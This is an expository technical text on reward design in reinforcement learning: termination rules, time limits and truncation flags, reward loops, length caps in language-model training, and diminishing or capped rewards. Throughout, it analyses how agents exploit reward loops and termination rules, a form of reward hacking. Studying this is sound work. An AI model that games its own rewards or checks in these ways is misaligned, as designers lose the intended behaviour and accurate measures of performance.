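Some training methods end an episode with a probability that rises as the agent breaks a rule more seriously, and shrink its rewards accordingly. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) points out that this shrinks penalties too. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for its task and a penalty of 3 for the power it uses, for a total of −2. Breaking a rule badly enough to have a 50% chance of ending the episode halves this to −1, so the robot gains by breaking the rule. The paper avoids this by making every term non-negative, replacing the power penalty with a reward that is highest when the robot uses no power.

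*Shape Your Body* (2026) uses a simpler rule, which replaces any negative reward total with 0 before adding a small survival bonus. A robot trained this way can never gain by falling. However, a slightly bad movement and a terrible one earn the same reward if both totals are below zero.

Making rewards positive brings back the incentive to stay alive without doing the task. *Shape Your Body* keeps that incentive small by giving at most 0.1 per step for survival and up to 3 for moving as commanded, before scaling for the length of a step.

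### Imitation learning and the reward after the end

Both problems occur in adversarial imitation learning, where an agent earns reward for acting like an expert. The reward depends on a second program, the discriminator, which estimates the probability D that an action came from the expert rather than the agent.

The choice of reward formula can matter as much as the expert's behaviour. Kostrikov and colleagues examined three common formulas. The first, −log(1 − D), makes every reward positive, which encourages the agent to avoid the end of the episode, while the second, log D, makes every reward negative, which encourages it to end the episode early. Their sum, log D − log(1 − D), can be positive or negative. But at the start of training the discriminator easily tells the agent from the expert, so most rewards are negative and agents often learn to end the episode early.

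An example with three states, A, B and a goal, illustrates the effect of positive rewards. The expert goes from A to B and then to the goal, while the agent goes from A to B, back to A, to B again and then to the goal. A fully trained discriminator gives the move from A to B a reward of about 0.30 and the move to the goal about 0.48, using base-10 logarithms. The move back gets almost nothing because the expert never makes it. At γ = 0.99, the expert's route has a return of 0.77 and the detour has a return of 1.06. With these rewards, the direct route is better only if γ is below about 0.73.

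Kostrikov and colleagues fix this by letting the discriminator judge the absorbing state as well. They add absorbing states to the records of both the expert and the agent, marked so that the discriminator can recognise them, and the agent learns from the reward they receive. If a is the reward per step in the absorbing state, ending the episode is worth an extra

γa / (1 − γ)

This has the same form as the final reward that makes a constant shift harmless, except that the program learns the amount from the expert. If the absorbing state also gets 0.30 per step, ending the episode in the three-state example is worth almost 30, while moving back and forth between A and B forever is worth about 15. If the expert never falls, the discriminator can learn that ending an episode by falling is unlike the expert's behavior and give it a low reward.

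In one set of experiments, people wearing virtual-reality headsets showed a simulated robot arm how to reach a block, or push one block next to another, as quickly as possible. With the always-positive reward and the usual treatment of the end of an episode, the agent failed completely despite 600 demonstrations. It quickly learned to imitate them when it was given a learned reward for the absorbing state that follows the end of an episode.

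In another test, they replaced the discriminator with a constant D of 0.5 on Hopper, a one-legged robot that has to hop forward without falling. The agent learned nothing from the expert but still got about a third of the expert's return, because every step gave the same positive reward. So an imitation method can appear to work on a task that rewards survival even if its discriminator has learned very little.

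The remedy can hinder learning in tasks with several end states, only some of which count as success, according to *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*. In that paper's tests, a version of the method also needed more experience than the standard one. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) notes that the method also turns a finite task into one that never ends, and that researchers have to modify the environment to add the extra states.

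### End states in recent robot training

Recent robot-learning papers use failure states for more than falls. In *Reference-Free Humanoid Skateboarding via Termination-Shaped Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a humanoid earns reward for moving a skateboard. Separate conditions end the episode if the robot stands with both feet on the deck, twists too far relative to the board or sinks into a crouch or crawl. Each condition rules out a way of riding that the designers did not want. Early in training, most episodes end because the foot that should be on the board has moved, which pushes the robot to plant that foot before it can collect much reward for moving. This approach can stop reward loops that the designers anticipate, but they have to add a condition for each new loop they find.

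In other papers, the episode ends when the robot strays from a recorded movement. *HoloMotion-1 Technical Report* (2026) describes limits of 0.25 for errors in the position of the pelvis and in the height of the wrists, ankles and pelvis. Ending early also saves computation. *MIMIC-MJX* (2025), which trains simulated animals to reproduce the movements of real ones, ends episodes early to avoid collecting data from states the animal cannot recover from.

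A fall should not count as failure for a robot that needs to learn to lie down or get up. *Embrace Collisions* (2025) covers movements such as crawling, in which the body is normally low, so an episode ends only if the robot is too far from its target position or pose when it should have reached it. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) teaches a robot to fall safely and get up again. Its episodes continue through falls and collisions unless the robot exceeds a speed limit, and rewards encourage the robot to avoid damage.

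*Stubborn* (2026) uses a compromise between ending the episode immediately and letting it continue, for a humanoid that has to follow a movement and recover from falls. While the robot is too far from the movement, each step has a fixed 0.5% probability of ending the episode, chosen to give the robot 200 steps on average to recover. This affects the return in the same way as lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to about 0.985 while the robot is off course. The robot can still earn reward for getting up, but a reward loop is worth less when the robot is on the ground than when it is standing.

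Failure states can also be introduced partway through training. In *Bicycle Acrobatics with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), some of the conditions that end an episode apply only after some training, or once the robot has begun to succeed. The delay gives the robot time to learn before mistakes cut its episodes short. It should also help early in training, when a robot that rarely succeeds has the most to gain from ending the episode.

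### Goals with no natural end

When the goal is to keep something going, such as balancing a pole, a success state can introduce a problem.

Suppose the pole-balancing task, which gives a reward of 1 per step, counts as solved and ends once the pole has stayed within one degree of vertical for 50 steps in a row. An agent that holds the pole steady would then end the episode and stop collecting reward. It would do better to let the pole tip to two degrees on the forty-ninth step, which restarts the count, and then straighten it. It could repeat this forever and keep collecting reward.

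Giving a large bonus for success would stop this, but nothing after the fiftieth step would then affect the agent's reward. It might leave the pole moving so fast that it falls a moment later. *AnyBody* (2025), a set of tests for robot arms, avoids this problem in a task where the arm has to reach a point. The arm is often still moving when it arrives, so the episode continues for a fixed time and the arm has to learn to stay there. When the task is to push an object across a line, the episode ends as soon as the object crosses it, because what happens afterwards doesn't matter.

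Balancing needs only a failure state for falling, and the kind of survival bonus that kept the humanoid from walking is appropriate here.

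## Time limits

An agent that neither succeeds nor fails could go on forever, so most training programs end each episode after a fixed number of steps. One purpose is to stop an agent from wandering in circles, according to *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, a post by the Farama Foundation, the non-profit that maintains the Gymnasium library. A time limit caps the reward an agent can collect from a loop, but the agent still has a reason to loop until time has nearly run out.

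Suppose the race has a limit of 1,000 steps and rewards are not discounted. An agent that goes straight to the finish gets 100. An agent that circles the whole time completes 100 circuits and also gets 100. The best plan is to circle 95 times, which takes 950 steps, and use the last 50 steps to finish, for a total of 195.

Raising the finishing bonus doesn't change this plan, because the agent collects the bonus either way. A penalty for running out of time doesn't change it either, because the agent never runs out. With a longer limit, the agent makes one more circuit for every ten extra steps. Only a limit below 60 steps removes the incentive, because the agent then doesn't have time to both make a circuit and finish. However, an agent that is still learning would rarely finish that quickly.

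This agent finishes every episode, so its success rate is perfect. A designer who watches for a rising return and a falling success rate will miss the loop, which is visible only in the length of the episodes.

### An agent that cannot see the clock

To follow this plan, the agent has to know how much time is left. If its state contains only the boat's position and speed and the targets, it can't tell the start of a circuit on step 10 from the start of one on step 960. The best it can do is leave the loop at random. If it has a 2% chance of heading for the finish before each circuit, it gets about 128 on average, and in about 14% of episodes it leaves too late to finish.

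Learning also suffers when the agent cannot observe how much time remains. At the start of a circuit, the best possible return is 195 with 1,000 steps left, 100 with 50 steps left and 4 with 40 steps left. An agent that cannot tell these situations apart receives conflicting targets for what looks like one state, and its estimate settles between them. Pardo and colleagues call this state-aliasing. They point out that the average also shifts with the agent's behaviour. The chance of an episode ending in the starting state appears to be 1/T for an agent that stays there for all T steps, and zero for one that always moves away.

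A simple example has two states, A and B. The agent starts in A, where it can stay for a reward of 0 or jump to B for a reward of 1. It can't leave B, and every further step there gives a reward of -1. The best plan is to wait in A and jump on the last step of the episode. An agent that can't observe how much time remains cannot learn this plan, and the best it can do is never jump.

In another test, the agent starts at a random place on a grid with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. Each move costs 1, staying put costs nothing, and the episode ends after three steps. An agent that could observe the time learned to go to the closest goal if it could reach it in time and otherwise to stay put, while an agent that couldn't always moved toward the closest goal, even when it was too far away to reach.

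The second agent's mistake comes from bootstrapping. Away from the goals, about one update in three falls on the last step, and the other two bootstrap from the next cell. A cell next to the large goal is worth 49. With γ = 0.99, the cell behind it gets an estimate of

⅔ × (0.99 × 49 − 1) + ⅓ × (−1) ≈ 31

The same rule gives about 12 for a cell four steps from the goal, although no agent can reach the goal from there in three steps.

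Pardo and colleagues also tested PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, with and without the remaining time as an extra input, on 19 simulated control tasks with ten random seeds each. At γ = 0.99, PPO without the time input often matched the other version at first but then levelled off, because better agents survive until the limit more often and so encounter more of the conflicting targets. At γ = 1, its performance often got drastically worse.

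In the Hopper task, which had a limit of 300 steps, the agent with a clock learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out to gain extra distance. At γ = 1, the agent without a clock learned to stay in place and collect the survival bonus. So hiding the clock does not reliably keep an agent out of a loop, even though a visible clock lets an agent time its exit from one.

Many agents do reasonably well without being told how much time remains. Pardo and colleagues suggest several reasons, including time limits so long that agents rarely reach them, observations that indirectly reveal the time (such as the distance covered), and discount factors low enough to reduce the confusion caused by not knowing the time.

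### Two targets at the cut-off

Hopper's final leap is the right action if only the 300 steps count, but not if the designer wants a robot that keeps hopping, because the robot would fall a moment later. The designer therefore has to decide whether the time limit is part of the task or only a way to restart training from varied positions.

If the limit belongs to the task, the value depends on the number of steps left, n, as well as the state. The update target is

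y = r + γV(s′, n − 1)

and on the last step it is just r, as at any other ending. If the limit is only a convenience, the usual target, r + γV(s′), applies at a cut-off as well.

A common mistake is to use only the reward r as the target at a cut-off when the task itself has no time limit. For example, if a task gives a reward of 1 per step forever, its value at γ = 0.99 is 100. The correct target at a cut-off is then 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, but the mistaken target is 1.

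The damage depends on how often cut-offs occur. With a limit of 100 steps, one update in 100 uses the mistaken target, so the estimate settles where

V = 1 + 0.99 × 0.99 × V

which gives about 50, half the true value. With a limit of 1,000 steps the estimate is about 91. The mistake has the same effect here as lowering the discount factor, from 0.99 to about 0.98 in the first case.

Pardo and colleagues call the correct treatment partial-episode bootstrapping. In their experiments, a Hopper agent trained this way on episodes of only 200 steps could hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. In another task, where a ball pushes a cube to one target after another, they trained agents on episodes of 50 steps and tested them for 1,000. The agent that bootstrapped at cut-offs reached far more targets than the one trained with ordinary PPO.

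They also tested learners that store and reuse past experience. On a gridworld with a 200-step limit, averaged over 30 seeds, a larger store made learning much worse when the learner treated cut-offs as endings. Stored cut-offs reflect where an earlier policy happened to be when time ran out, so they become misleading as the policy changes. With correct bootstrapping, learning was much faster and the size of the store hardly mattered.

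The correction relies on a good estimate of the value of the state at the cut-off. If every episode starts in the same place and ends early, the agent may never see what comes later, so its estimate may be a guess. Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting states.

### What the correction does to loops

Bootstrapping at the time limit, the correction that let Hopper keep hopping, also restores the full value of an unwanted loop. In the race at γ = 0.999, circling forever is worth slightly more than finishing. If the learner bootstraps at the 1,000-step limit, it values each cut-off as if the circuits would continue forever, so the best policy is to circle and never finish. This agent gets an undiscounted return of 100 per episode, while one that treats the limit as the end of the task and observes the time gets 195.

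Treating a time-limit cut-off as a true ending can make the loop look worse than finishing, but only while the agent is looping. When the agent circles for whole episodes, one update in 1,000 makes this mistake, which has the same effect as a discount factor of about 0.998. Circling then seems to be worth about 50. Finishing seems to be worth about 91, even if cut-offs are just as frequent on the way to the line, so the agent learns to finish. Its episodes then last only 50 steps, so it no longer reaches the time limit. One more circuit before finishing now looks very slightly better than finishing directly, and the agent may drift back into the loop.

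Bootstrapping past the time limit has a worse effect without discounting, because the learner is then estimating an endless sum of rewards and its estimate for a loop keeps growing.

The mistaken target is still not a sensible defence against reward loops. It lowers the value of everything that takes a long time, including the behaviour the designer wants, by an amount that depends on the limit and the agent's current policy. Correcting the target later could also bring the loop back. If the limit is a training convenience, the designer has to remove the loop from the reward itself.

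### Two signals in place of one

OpenAI Gym, for years the most common interface for reinforcement learning tasks, made this mistake easy. Each step returned a single flag, "done", which was true whenever the environment needed to restart. A separate dictionary recorded whether a time limit was the cause, but many programmers did not know about it. The Farama Foundation's *v0.25.0 Release notes* state that most implementations of deep reinforcement learning algorithms were incorrect for this reason.

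DQN is a common algorithm that bootstraps. In July 2022, the Farama Foundation checked the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial", and only the one from TensorFlow Agents handled time limits correctly.

In Gym since version 0.26, and in every version of Gymnasium, each step returns two flags, "terminated" and "truncated". The learner drops the discounted value of the next state from its target only if "terminated" is true, and the environment restarts if either flag is true. The developers considered keeping one flag that carried extra information, or returning a discount factor instead, as TensorFlow Agents does. They rejected both designs because old code would still have run without an error, so nobody would have had to correct it. They also wanted the interface to describe the task and leave discounting to the algorithm.

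A time limit does not always count as truncation. If the limit is part of the task, the Farama Foundation classes it as a termination, and the state should include the time left. Gymnasium provides an optional wrapper (a layer of code around the environment) that adds the current step to what the agent observes. Truncation can also happen without a time limit, for example when a robot leaves a test area whose boundary is only a physical restriction of the laboratory. A learner that bootstraps at that point does not treat leaving as a failure.

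Newer libraries, including *Jaxnasium* (2026) and Gymnax from version 1.0, have adopted the two flags. Jaxnasium restarts an environment as soon as an episode ends, so the observation it returns belongs to the next episode. It stores the last observation of the old episode separately, because otherwise a learner would bootstrap from the wrong state even if it handled both flags correctly.

### Atari scores with and without a cap

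Time limits also affect comparisons between agents. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, found that most recent papers ended a game after 30 minutes of play, while an influential set of guidelines used 5 minutes. In easy games such as Atlantis, the agent never dies and its score grows roughly in proportion to the time allowed, so the same agent scores about six times as much under the 30-minute limit.

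A time limit can also hide differences between agents. In Atlantis and Video Pinball, three leading agents had almost identical scores because all of them were still playing when time ran out. Toromanoff and colleagues thought one published Atlantis score, 2,311,815, was impossible to reach in 30 minutes.

They proposed letting games run on, with a limit of 100 hours in practice, and scored agents on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is the human world record. These are the results for their own agent, Rainbow-IQN, over 58 games:

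| Time allowed | Median score | Mean score | Games above the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.61% | 17.62% | 0 |
| 30 minutes | 2.81% | 20.18% | 1 |
| No limit | 3.13% | 30.89% | 4 |

In Atlantis, Defender and Asteroids, the agent was still gaining points after 100 hours. Toromanoff and colleagues marked these games as "infinite gameplay" and counted each as 200% of the record. Those three games contribute about 10 percentage points to the mean of 30.89%, so the median is a better guide to how the agent plays in general.

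Removing the cap exposed faults in the emulator. BattleZone sometimes reached a state in which 20 hours of random actions neither earned a reward nor ended the game. Toromanoff and colleagues therefore ended any game after 5 minutes without a reward. This rule stops an agent that is stuck earning nothing, but it doesn't stop a reward loop whose rewards come more often than every 5 minutes.

Toromanoff and colleagues found infinite reward loops in several games. In Bank Heist, bonuses reappear when the player changes level, and the agent learned to take the same bonus repeatedly until time ran out. It did this throughout training and never reached a good score. Similar behaviour appeared in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham. Toromanoff and colleagues describe these loops as suboptimal, so they resemble the Road Runner agent's loop more than the boat's. A short time limit would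 have reduced the reward from the loops without helping the agent find a better strategy.

Later agents have done much better on the same scale. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) lists four with medians between about 25% and 51%. The scale does not set a time limit for games, so the comparison with 3.13% is only approximate.

### Length caps for language models

When a language model is trained by reinforcement learning, each token it writes (a word or part of a word) is a step, so a cap on response length is a time limit. If the model reaches the cap while it is still reasoning, it has given no answer, and the trainer has to decide what reward to give the unfinished response.

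*DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and several universities, trains a model on mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 otherwise. By default, the system penalized truncated responses, so sound reasoning could lose reward only because it was long. The researchers first excluded truncated responses from the update, which they call Overlong Filtering. The model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 30% to 36%.

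The researchers later added a penalty that starts before the cap. It rises steadily from 0 at 16,384 tokens to 1 at 20,480 tokens, where generation stops. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens therefore scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Correct answers always score at least 0 and wrong ones at most −1, so a model cannot gain by replacing a long correct answer with a short wrong one. The penalty raised the AIME score from 38% to 41%. The researchers added their changes one at a time, so the gains may depend on the order. *ReSPO* (2026) uses the same kind of penalty, starting at 4,096 tokens.

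DAPO cannot bootstrap at the cap because it has no value estimates. It builds on GRPO, which compares the reward for each response with the rewards for other responses to the same question. Filtering is the nearest substitute and, much like bootstrapping, has the side effect that responses are no longer penalized for reaching the cap. In tests reported in *VL Norm* (2025), filtering produced the longest responses and the gradual penalty the shortest. Neither was effective, and *VL Norm* suggests that the penalty limited exploration.

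In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) saw the same effect when they trained models to write code. Responses grew towards the cap faster when they left more truncated responses out of the update. When they left out all of them, performance rose quickly and then fell. Their remedy leaves out a truncated response only if it isn't known to be wrong, doesn't end in repetition, and is chosen by a random draw. A model that fills its response by repeating itself therefore still loses reward for reaching the cap.

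Their test for repetition is whether the last 128 tokens match the 128 before them. This catches a repeated passage of 64 tokens but misses one of 100, because 128 is not a multiple of 100. Longer cycles also occur. *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026) examined 45,000 responses from three models with a cap of 65,536 tokens, and only 31 reached the cap. In 25 of these, the last 4,096 tokens were an exact repetition, with a cycle of up to 2,048 tokens. The generous cap therefore mostly stopped repetitive text, although these models were answering questions, not training, so they were not repeating themselves for reward.

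Trainers can also tell a language model how much time it has left. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, told agents their total and remaining budget on every turn, counted in tokens, steps or calls to other software. Even with this information, untrained models struggled to succeed within the budget. Training with penalties for overspending substantially improved both their success within budget and how often they stopped in time, including for budgets not seen in training. The agents' only task reward was for success at the end, so they could not use leftover time to collect more of it.

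### What short limits cost

A short limit can teach an agent to avoid long solutions even when they are better. In *PAEC* (2026), about a tenth of responses hit a cap of 3,072 tokens at the start of training, and fewer did as the model adapted. *PAEC* acknowledges that the cap discourages long reasoning, and that models that rely on long reasoning might benefit from a larger one.

Penalties for length can have the same effect. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), a paper on agents that judge code, compared runs with different length controls. With a constant penalty, the median response fell from 17,200 to 12,900 tokens and the median number of turns from 10 to 7, but the success rate also fell, from 62.3% to 59.1%. The paper's own method penalizes a long attempt only if it earned a reward of at least 0.9 and at least a quarter of the attempts at the same problem earned the top reward. Failed attempts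 and rare successes on hard problems are therefore not penalized.

A large enough penalty can make giving up the best policy. Among the reward rules that Lamb and colleagues tested, the one that generally produced the best compliance gives 1 for success within the budget, 0 for failure within it and −1 for exceeding it by any amount. But suppose an agent that tries a hard task either succeeds within the budget, with probability p, or exceeds it. Trying returns 2p − 1 on average and stopping at once returns 0, so the agent does better to give up whenever p is below one half.

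A time limit can change an agent's behaviour even when it is never enforced. *OWE-Bench* (2026) gives agents long engineering tasks and tells them how much time they have. In one comparison, no Claude Opus run reached its limit, so the runs differed only in the limit the model had been told. Across five tasks, halving the limit lowered Opus's score by 11 points. On an aircraft task, raising the limit from 8 hours to 16 increased the score by 10.8 points, with an uncertainty range of 2.1 to 19.3.

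Short limits can also make a capable agent score poorly. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested one model with a range of token caps. Caps of 64 tokens or fewer truncated every answer, a cap of 256 truncated 59.2%, and a cap of 1,024 truncated 0.2%. The paper recommends raising the cap and measuring again whenever a low score comes with many truncated answers. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), the 90-minute limit ended 518 of the 660 unresolved runs while the agent was still working. These results don't show whether the agents would have finished with more time.

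More time does not always help. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compared agents trained on recorded runs of different maximum lengths, labelled 4K to 16K. The 4K agent tended to give up too early. The 16K agent was the best at recovering from setbacks, but on easier tasks it often produced a working program, noticed a small formatting flaw, and then kept correcting it or broke the program. On one such task, the 8K agent succeeded in five of eight attempts and the 16K agent in three of eight. The 16K agent's runs were also nearly twice as long.

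## Rewards that shrink or stop with repetition

Under a time limit, every circuit of the race earns as much as the one before. A designer can also make the reward depend on how often the agent has already earned it. The new-best reward for progress works this way, since the agent earns nothing for repeating progress it has already made.

The table shows several rules of this kind applied to the race, where a circuit takes 10 steps and normally earns a reward of 1, and the finish is 50 steps away and worth 100. The last two columns give the number of circuits an agent should complete before heading for the finish.

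| Rule | Reward for the nth circuit | Total if the agent circles forever | Circuits at γ = 0.999 | Circuits at γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | no limit | never finishes | never finishes |
| Once only | 1, then 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Quota of 3 | 1 up to n = 3, then 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Cap of 2.5 on the total | 1, 1, 0.5, then 0 | 2.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Geometric decay | 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ | 10 | 1 | 22 |
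| Decay with the count | 1/n | no limit | 1 | 10 |
| Decay with its square root | 1/√n | no limit | 1 | 100 |
| Target of 3, penalty for excess | 1 up to n = 3, then −1 | falls without limit | 3 | 3 |
| Penalty of 1.5 for each repeat | 1, then −0.5 | falls without limit | 1 | 1 |

Under geometric decay, each reward is a fixed fraction q of the previous one, and the total approaches r/(1 − q), where r is the first reward. With r = 1 and q = 0.9, the total approaches 10. Geometric decay is therefore saturating, meaning that the total reward approaches or reaches a ceiling. Once-only rewards, quotas and caps are also saturating. Rewards of 1/n or 1/√n on the nth circuit are not, because their totals grow without limit. After a million circuits, the total is about 14 for 1/n and about 2,000 for 1/√n.

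A target level suits behaviour that is useful in moderation, and researchers have set such targets for language models.

### When the agent stops

An agent can leave a loop even when the loop's total undiscounted reward is infinite, and it can do so sooner than when the total is finite. At γ = 0.9999, the agent leaves after 10 circuits under the 1/n rule, whose total is infinite, and after 22 under geometric decay, whose total is 10.

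The agent leaves when the next reward is worth less than the delay it causes. Let F be the value of heading for the finish now. Another circuit brings a reward x after k steps and puts off the finish by k steps, so it is worthwhile only if

γ^(k−1)x > (1 − γ^k)F

At γ = 0.999, F is 95.2, and a delay of 10 steps reduces it by about 1%, or 0.948. The reward for the circuit, x, is also slightly discounted, so it must be at least 0.956 to make up for the delay. With rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.81, the agent loops once and then finishes, because the second reward is below that threshold. The rewards only get smaller, so it has no reason to return to the loop on the way.

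Without discounting or a penalty per step, delaying the finish doesn't reduce its value, so any positive reward justifies another circuit. Under geometric decay, n circuits followed by the finish return 10(1 − 0.9ⁿ) + 100. This rises toward 110 as n grows, so adding a circuit improves any plan that finishes. But an agent that never finishes gets only 10, so there is no best policy.

With a time limit of 1,000 steps, an optimal policy exists again, but it still circles 95 times before finishing. The decay reduces the return from 195 to about 110 without saving any time. A penalty of 0.01 per step would help, because each circuit would then lose the agent 0.1 and it would leave after 22 circuits. With a quota, even a tiny step penalty is enough to make the agent leave once the last reward is gone.

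The threshold also depends on how much the finish is currently worth to the agent. At γ = 0.999, if the finish is 2,000 steps away, the threshold drops to 0.136 and the agent should circle 19 times under geometric decay instead of once. The threshold also drops if the finish is 50 steps away but the agent reaches it in only a tenth of its attempts and otherwise gets nothing, in which case it should circle 23 times first. Agents early in training are usually in this position, so a decay rate that works for a trained agent may still leave an untrained one circling for a while.

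### Capping the total and clipping each reward

Reward clipping, which Chrabaszcz and colleagues chose not to use, limits the size of each reward but not the total. The original DQN agents for Atari changed every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 so that the same learning settings would work for games with very different scores.

In the race, clipping leaves the reward for a circuit at 1 but cuts the reward for finishing from 100 to 1. At γ = 0.99, finishing is then worth 0.61 and the loop is still worth 9.6, so clipping can make a loop optimal when it wasn't before.

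### Remembering what has been collected

Like the new-best reward, all these rewards depend on the agent's history, so the agent needs to observe more than its current position.

Suppose the first circuit earns 20 and later ones earn nothing, with γ = 0.999. Circling once and then finishing returns about 114. An agent that cannot observe whether it has already collected the 20 must use the same action probabilities every time it reaches the start of the circuit. Always finishing returns 95, and always circling returns 20. The agent does best by heading for the finish with a probability of about 0.2 each time, which returns about 107 on average.

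The problem disappears if the agent can see which rewards it has already collected, as when a target stays down after the boat hits it or a shelf is left empty. Otherwise the designer has to add the counts to what the agent observes, and each once-only reward then doubles the number of states, as each target did in the cycle check.

A designer can often use much less memory. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) proposes a small machine with a fixed set of internal states, which moves between them when certain events happen. The rewards depend on the machine's current state. In the paper's example, an agent on a grid has to bring coffee to an office. Picking up the coffee earns nothing but moves the machine to its second state, and reaching the office earns 1 only in that state. Stepping on a decoration ends the task with no reward.

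The reward depends on the agent's history as well as its position. The machine's state records the relevant history, so ordinary learning algorithms work again if the agent observes both that state and its position. A reward that can be collected only once needs two machine states, and one that can be collected up to three times needs four.

Toro Icarte and colleagues note that a reward machine cannot express a reward that depends on how many times the agent has reached a state, because that count can grow without limit. A reward machine therefore cannot give a reward of exactly 1/n on the nth visit, but a designer can stop counting at some number and give no reward after that.

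The extra states may slow learning less than one might expect. Because the designer wrote the machine, the learner can work out what reward each move would have earned in any of the machine's states. For example, when it walks to the office without coffee, it can also learn what the same walk would have earned with coffee.

### Diminishing returns over a whole run

Separate counters do not work well when rewards overlap. If a drone photographs ten map cells and six of them are in its earlier photos, it gains four new cells. A count of visits to its current position does not measure this overlap.

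Prajapat, Mutný and colleagues (2023), in *Submodular Reinforcement Learning*, therefore give the reward to the whole set of states an agent visits in an episode. They require this reward, F, to have diminishing returns. If B contains everything in A and v is in neither, then

F(A ∪ {v}) − F(A) ≥ F(B ∪ {v}) − F(B)

A reward function is submodular if a new state adds at least as much to a short list of states as to a longer list that contains the short one. Quotas fit this definition. If an agent has collected cᵢ items of kind i, and at most dᵢ of them count, the total reward is the sum of min(cᵢ, dᵢ) over all kinds.

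Giving the agent its full history makes the number of states grow exponentially. Prajapat and colleagues also prove that, under a common assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best return on all such tasks, even when they are deterministic.

SubPO is a practical method that trains an agent on the reward each new state adds, given the states it has already visited. In ordinary training, a state earns its full reward on every visit. In a simulated survey of gorilla nests, the ordinary agent got stuck over an area with many nests, while the SubPO agent covered more ground. In a car-racing task, the reward was the area of track covered by a camera on the car. The ordinary agent explored a little before learning to stay near the start, while the SubPO agent learned to drive round the track. A simulated four-legged robot stood still under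 ordinary training but explored under SubPO.

The stationary car and robot are each in a reward loop with a single state, and staying in that loop is the best policy for the reward they were given. Prajapat and colleagues acknowledge that standard methods could train the car with a different reward, so the comparison doesn't show that such tasks require submodular rewards.

If a task has no randomness and always starts in the same place, an agent that observes only its position and the current step can in principle do as well as one with a full record of its history. It can follow the same path in every episode, so the step number is enough to work out what it has already collected. In a building with two rooms joined by a corridor, though, SubPO without a record did not find such a policy and explored mainly one room, while the version with a record learned to explore the other as well.

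On small tasks, SubPO is guaranteed to obtain at least 1 − c of the best return if no reward ever loses more than a fraction c of its original value. With c = 0.3, that is 70%. Once-only rewards and quotas limit loops most firmly, but they reduce the reward to nothing, so c is 1 and the guaranteed share is zero. *Scalable Submodular Policy Optimization via Pruned Submodularity Graph* (2025) continues this work for problems such as path planning and coverage.

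### Counting only the best reward

A more drastic option is to change what the agent maximises. Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt (2024), in *To the Max*, replace the sum of rewards with the largest one:

max(r₁, γr₂, γ²r₃, …)

Collecting the same reward again then adds nothing. In the race, the loop is worth at most 1 however long the agent stays in it, and finishing is better at any discount factor above about 0.891. With ordinary returns, finishing stops being better above some discount factor less than 1.

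The agent still needs to remember the best reward so far. In an example from the paper, the agent first receives 6 and then chooses between two gambles. One gives 12 or 0 and the other gives 9 or 7, each with equal chances. Without discounting, the risky gamble yields a best reward of 12 or 6, an average of 9, while the safer one averages 8. Without the earlier 6, the risky gamble would average only 6, and the agent should choose the safer one.

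*Maximum Reward Formulation In Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proposed a simpler update without this memory. Veviurko and colleagues show that it gives the right values only when nothing is random. In the example above, it would give the gambles values of 6 and 8, and the agent would choose the wrong one.

Veviurko and colleagues tested their method in a maze, where an agent steered a ball towards a goal in episodes that always lasted 1,000 steps. In some versions, only every second, third or fourth cell along the way gave a reward, and cells closer to the goal gave more. All the agents soon learned to stay in a rewarding cell. When the rewarding cells were far apart, agents trained on the sum of rewards often remained there, although reaching the goal would have earned more. Agents trained on the maximum reward learned to reach the goal at every spacing.

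The researchers offer two explanations. The first is that an agent that already has a cell's reward can leave and explore without losing anything. The second is that the training target for the best reward is that reward itself, with no estimate of later value that keeps changing during training. The experiment does not test the two explanations separately. In two harder tasks, in which a robot arm pushes or slides a puck to a target, the maximum-reward version of TD3 learned to get the puck to the target, while the standard version failed completely.

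The method suits tasks with one goal. It would be useless for balancing a pole, because the highest single reward is the same whether the agent holds the pole up for one step or a thousand. It also ignores penalties. In a small example from the 2020 paper, an agent trained this way accepts a penalty of 8 to reach a reward of 9.

### Item quotas in Minecraft

*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) used reward quotas to train an agent to make a diamond pickaxe in Minecraft. The agent, pretrained on videos of people playing, had 10 minutes to obtain a long sequence of items, from logs and planks to iron tools and diamonds. It received a reward for each item, up to a quota of roughly the number a human player would need.

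| Item | Number rewarded | Reward for each |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 8 | 1/8 |
| Planks | 20 | 1/20 |
| Crafting table | 1 | 1 |
| Coal | 5 | 2/5 |
| Iron ore | 3 | 4/3 |
| Iron pickaxe | 1 | 4 |
| Diamond | no limit | 8/3 |
| Diamond pickaxe | no limit | 8 |

The researchers chose a base reward for each item, from 1 for wood and stone to 8 for diamond, and divided it by the item's quota. Without the division, 20 planks would have earned 20 times as much as a crafting table, so the agent might have made planks and neglected the table. A quota alone would have kept the agent from making planks endlessly, but the agent could still have made far too many before reaching the quota.

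The quota on crafting tables also guards against a loop. A player can put a table down and pick it up again, so without the quota, an agent could repeat this every few seconds for more reward. The researchers set no limit on rewards for diamonds and diamond pickaxes, to encourage the agent to keep mining after its first pickaxe. Unlimited diamond rewards are safe only if dropping a diamond and picking it up again does not count as finding another.

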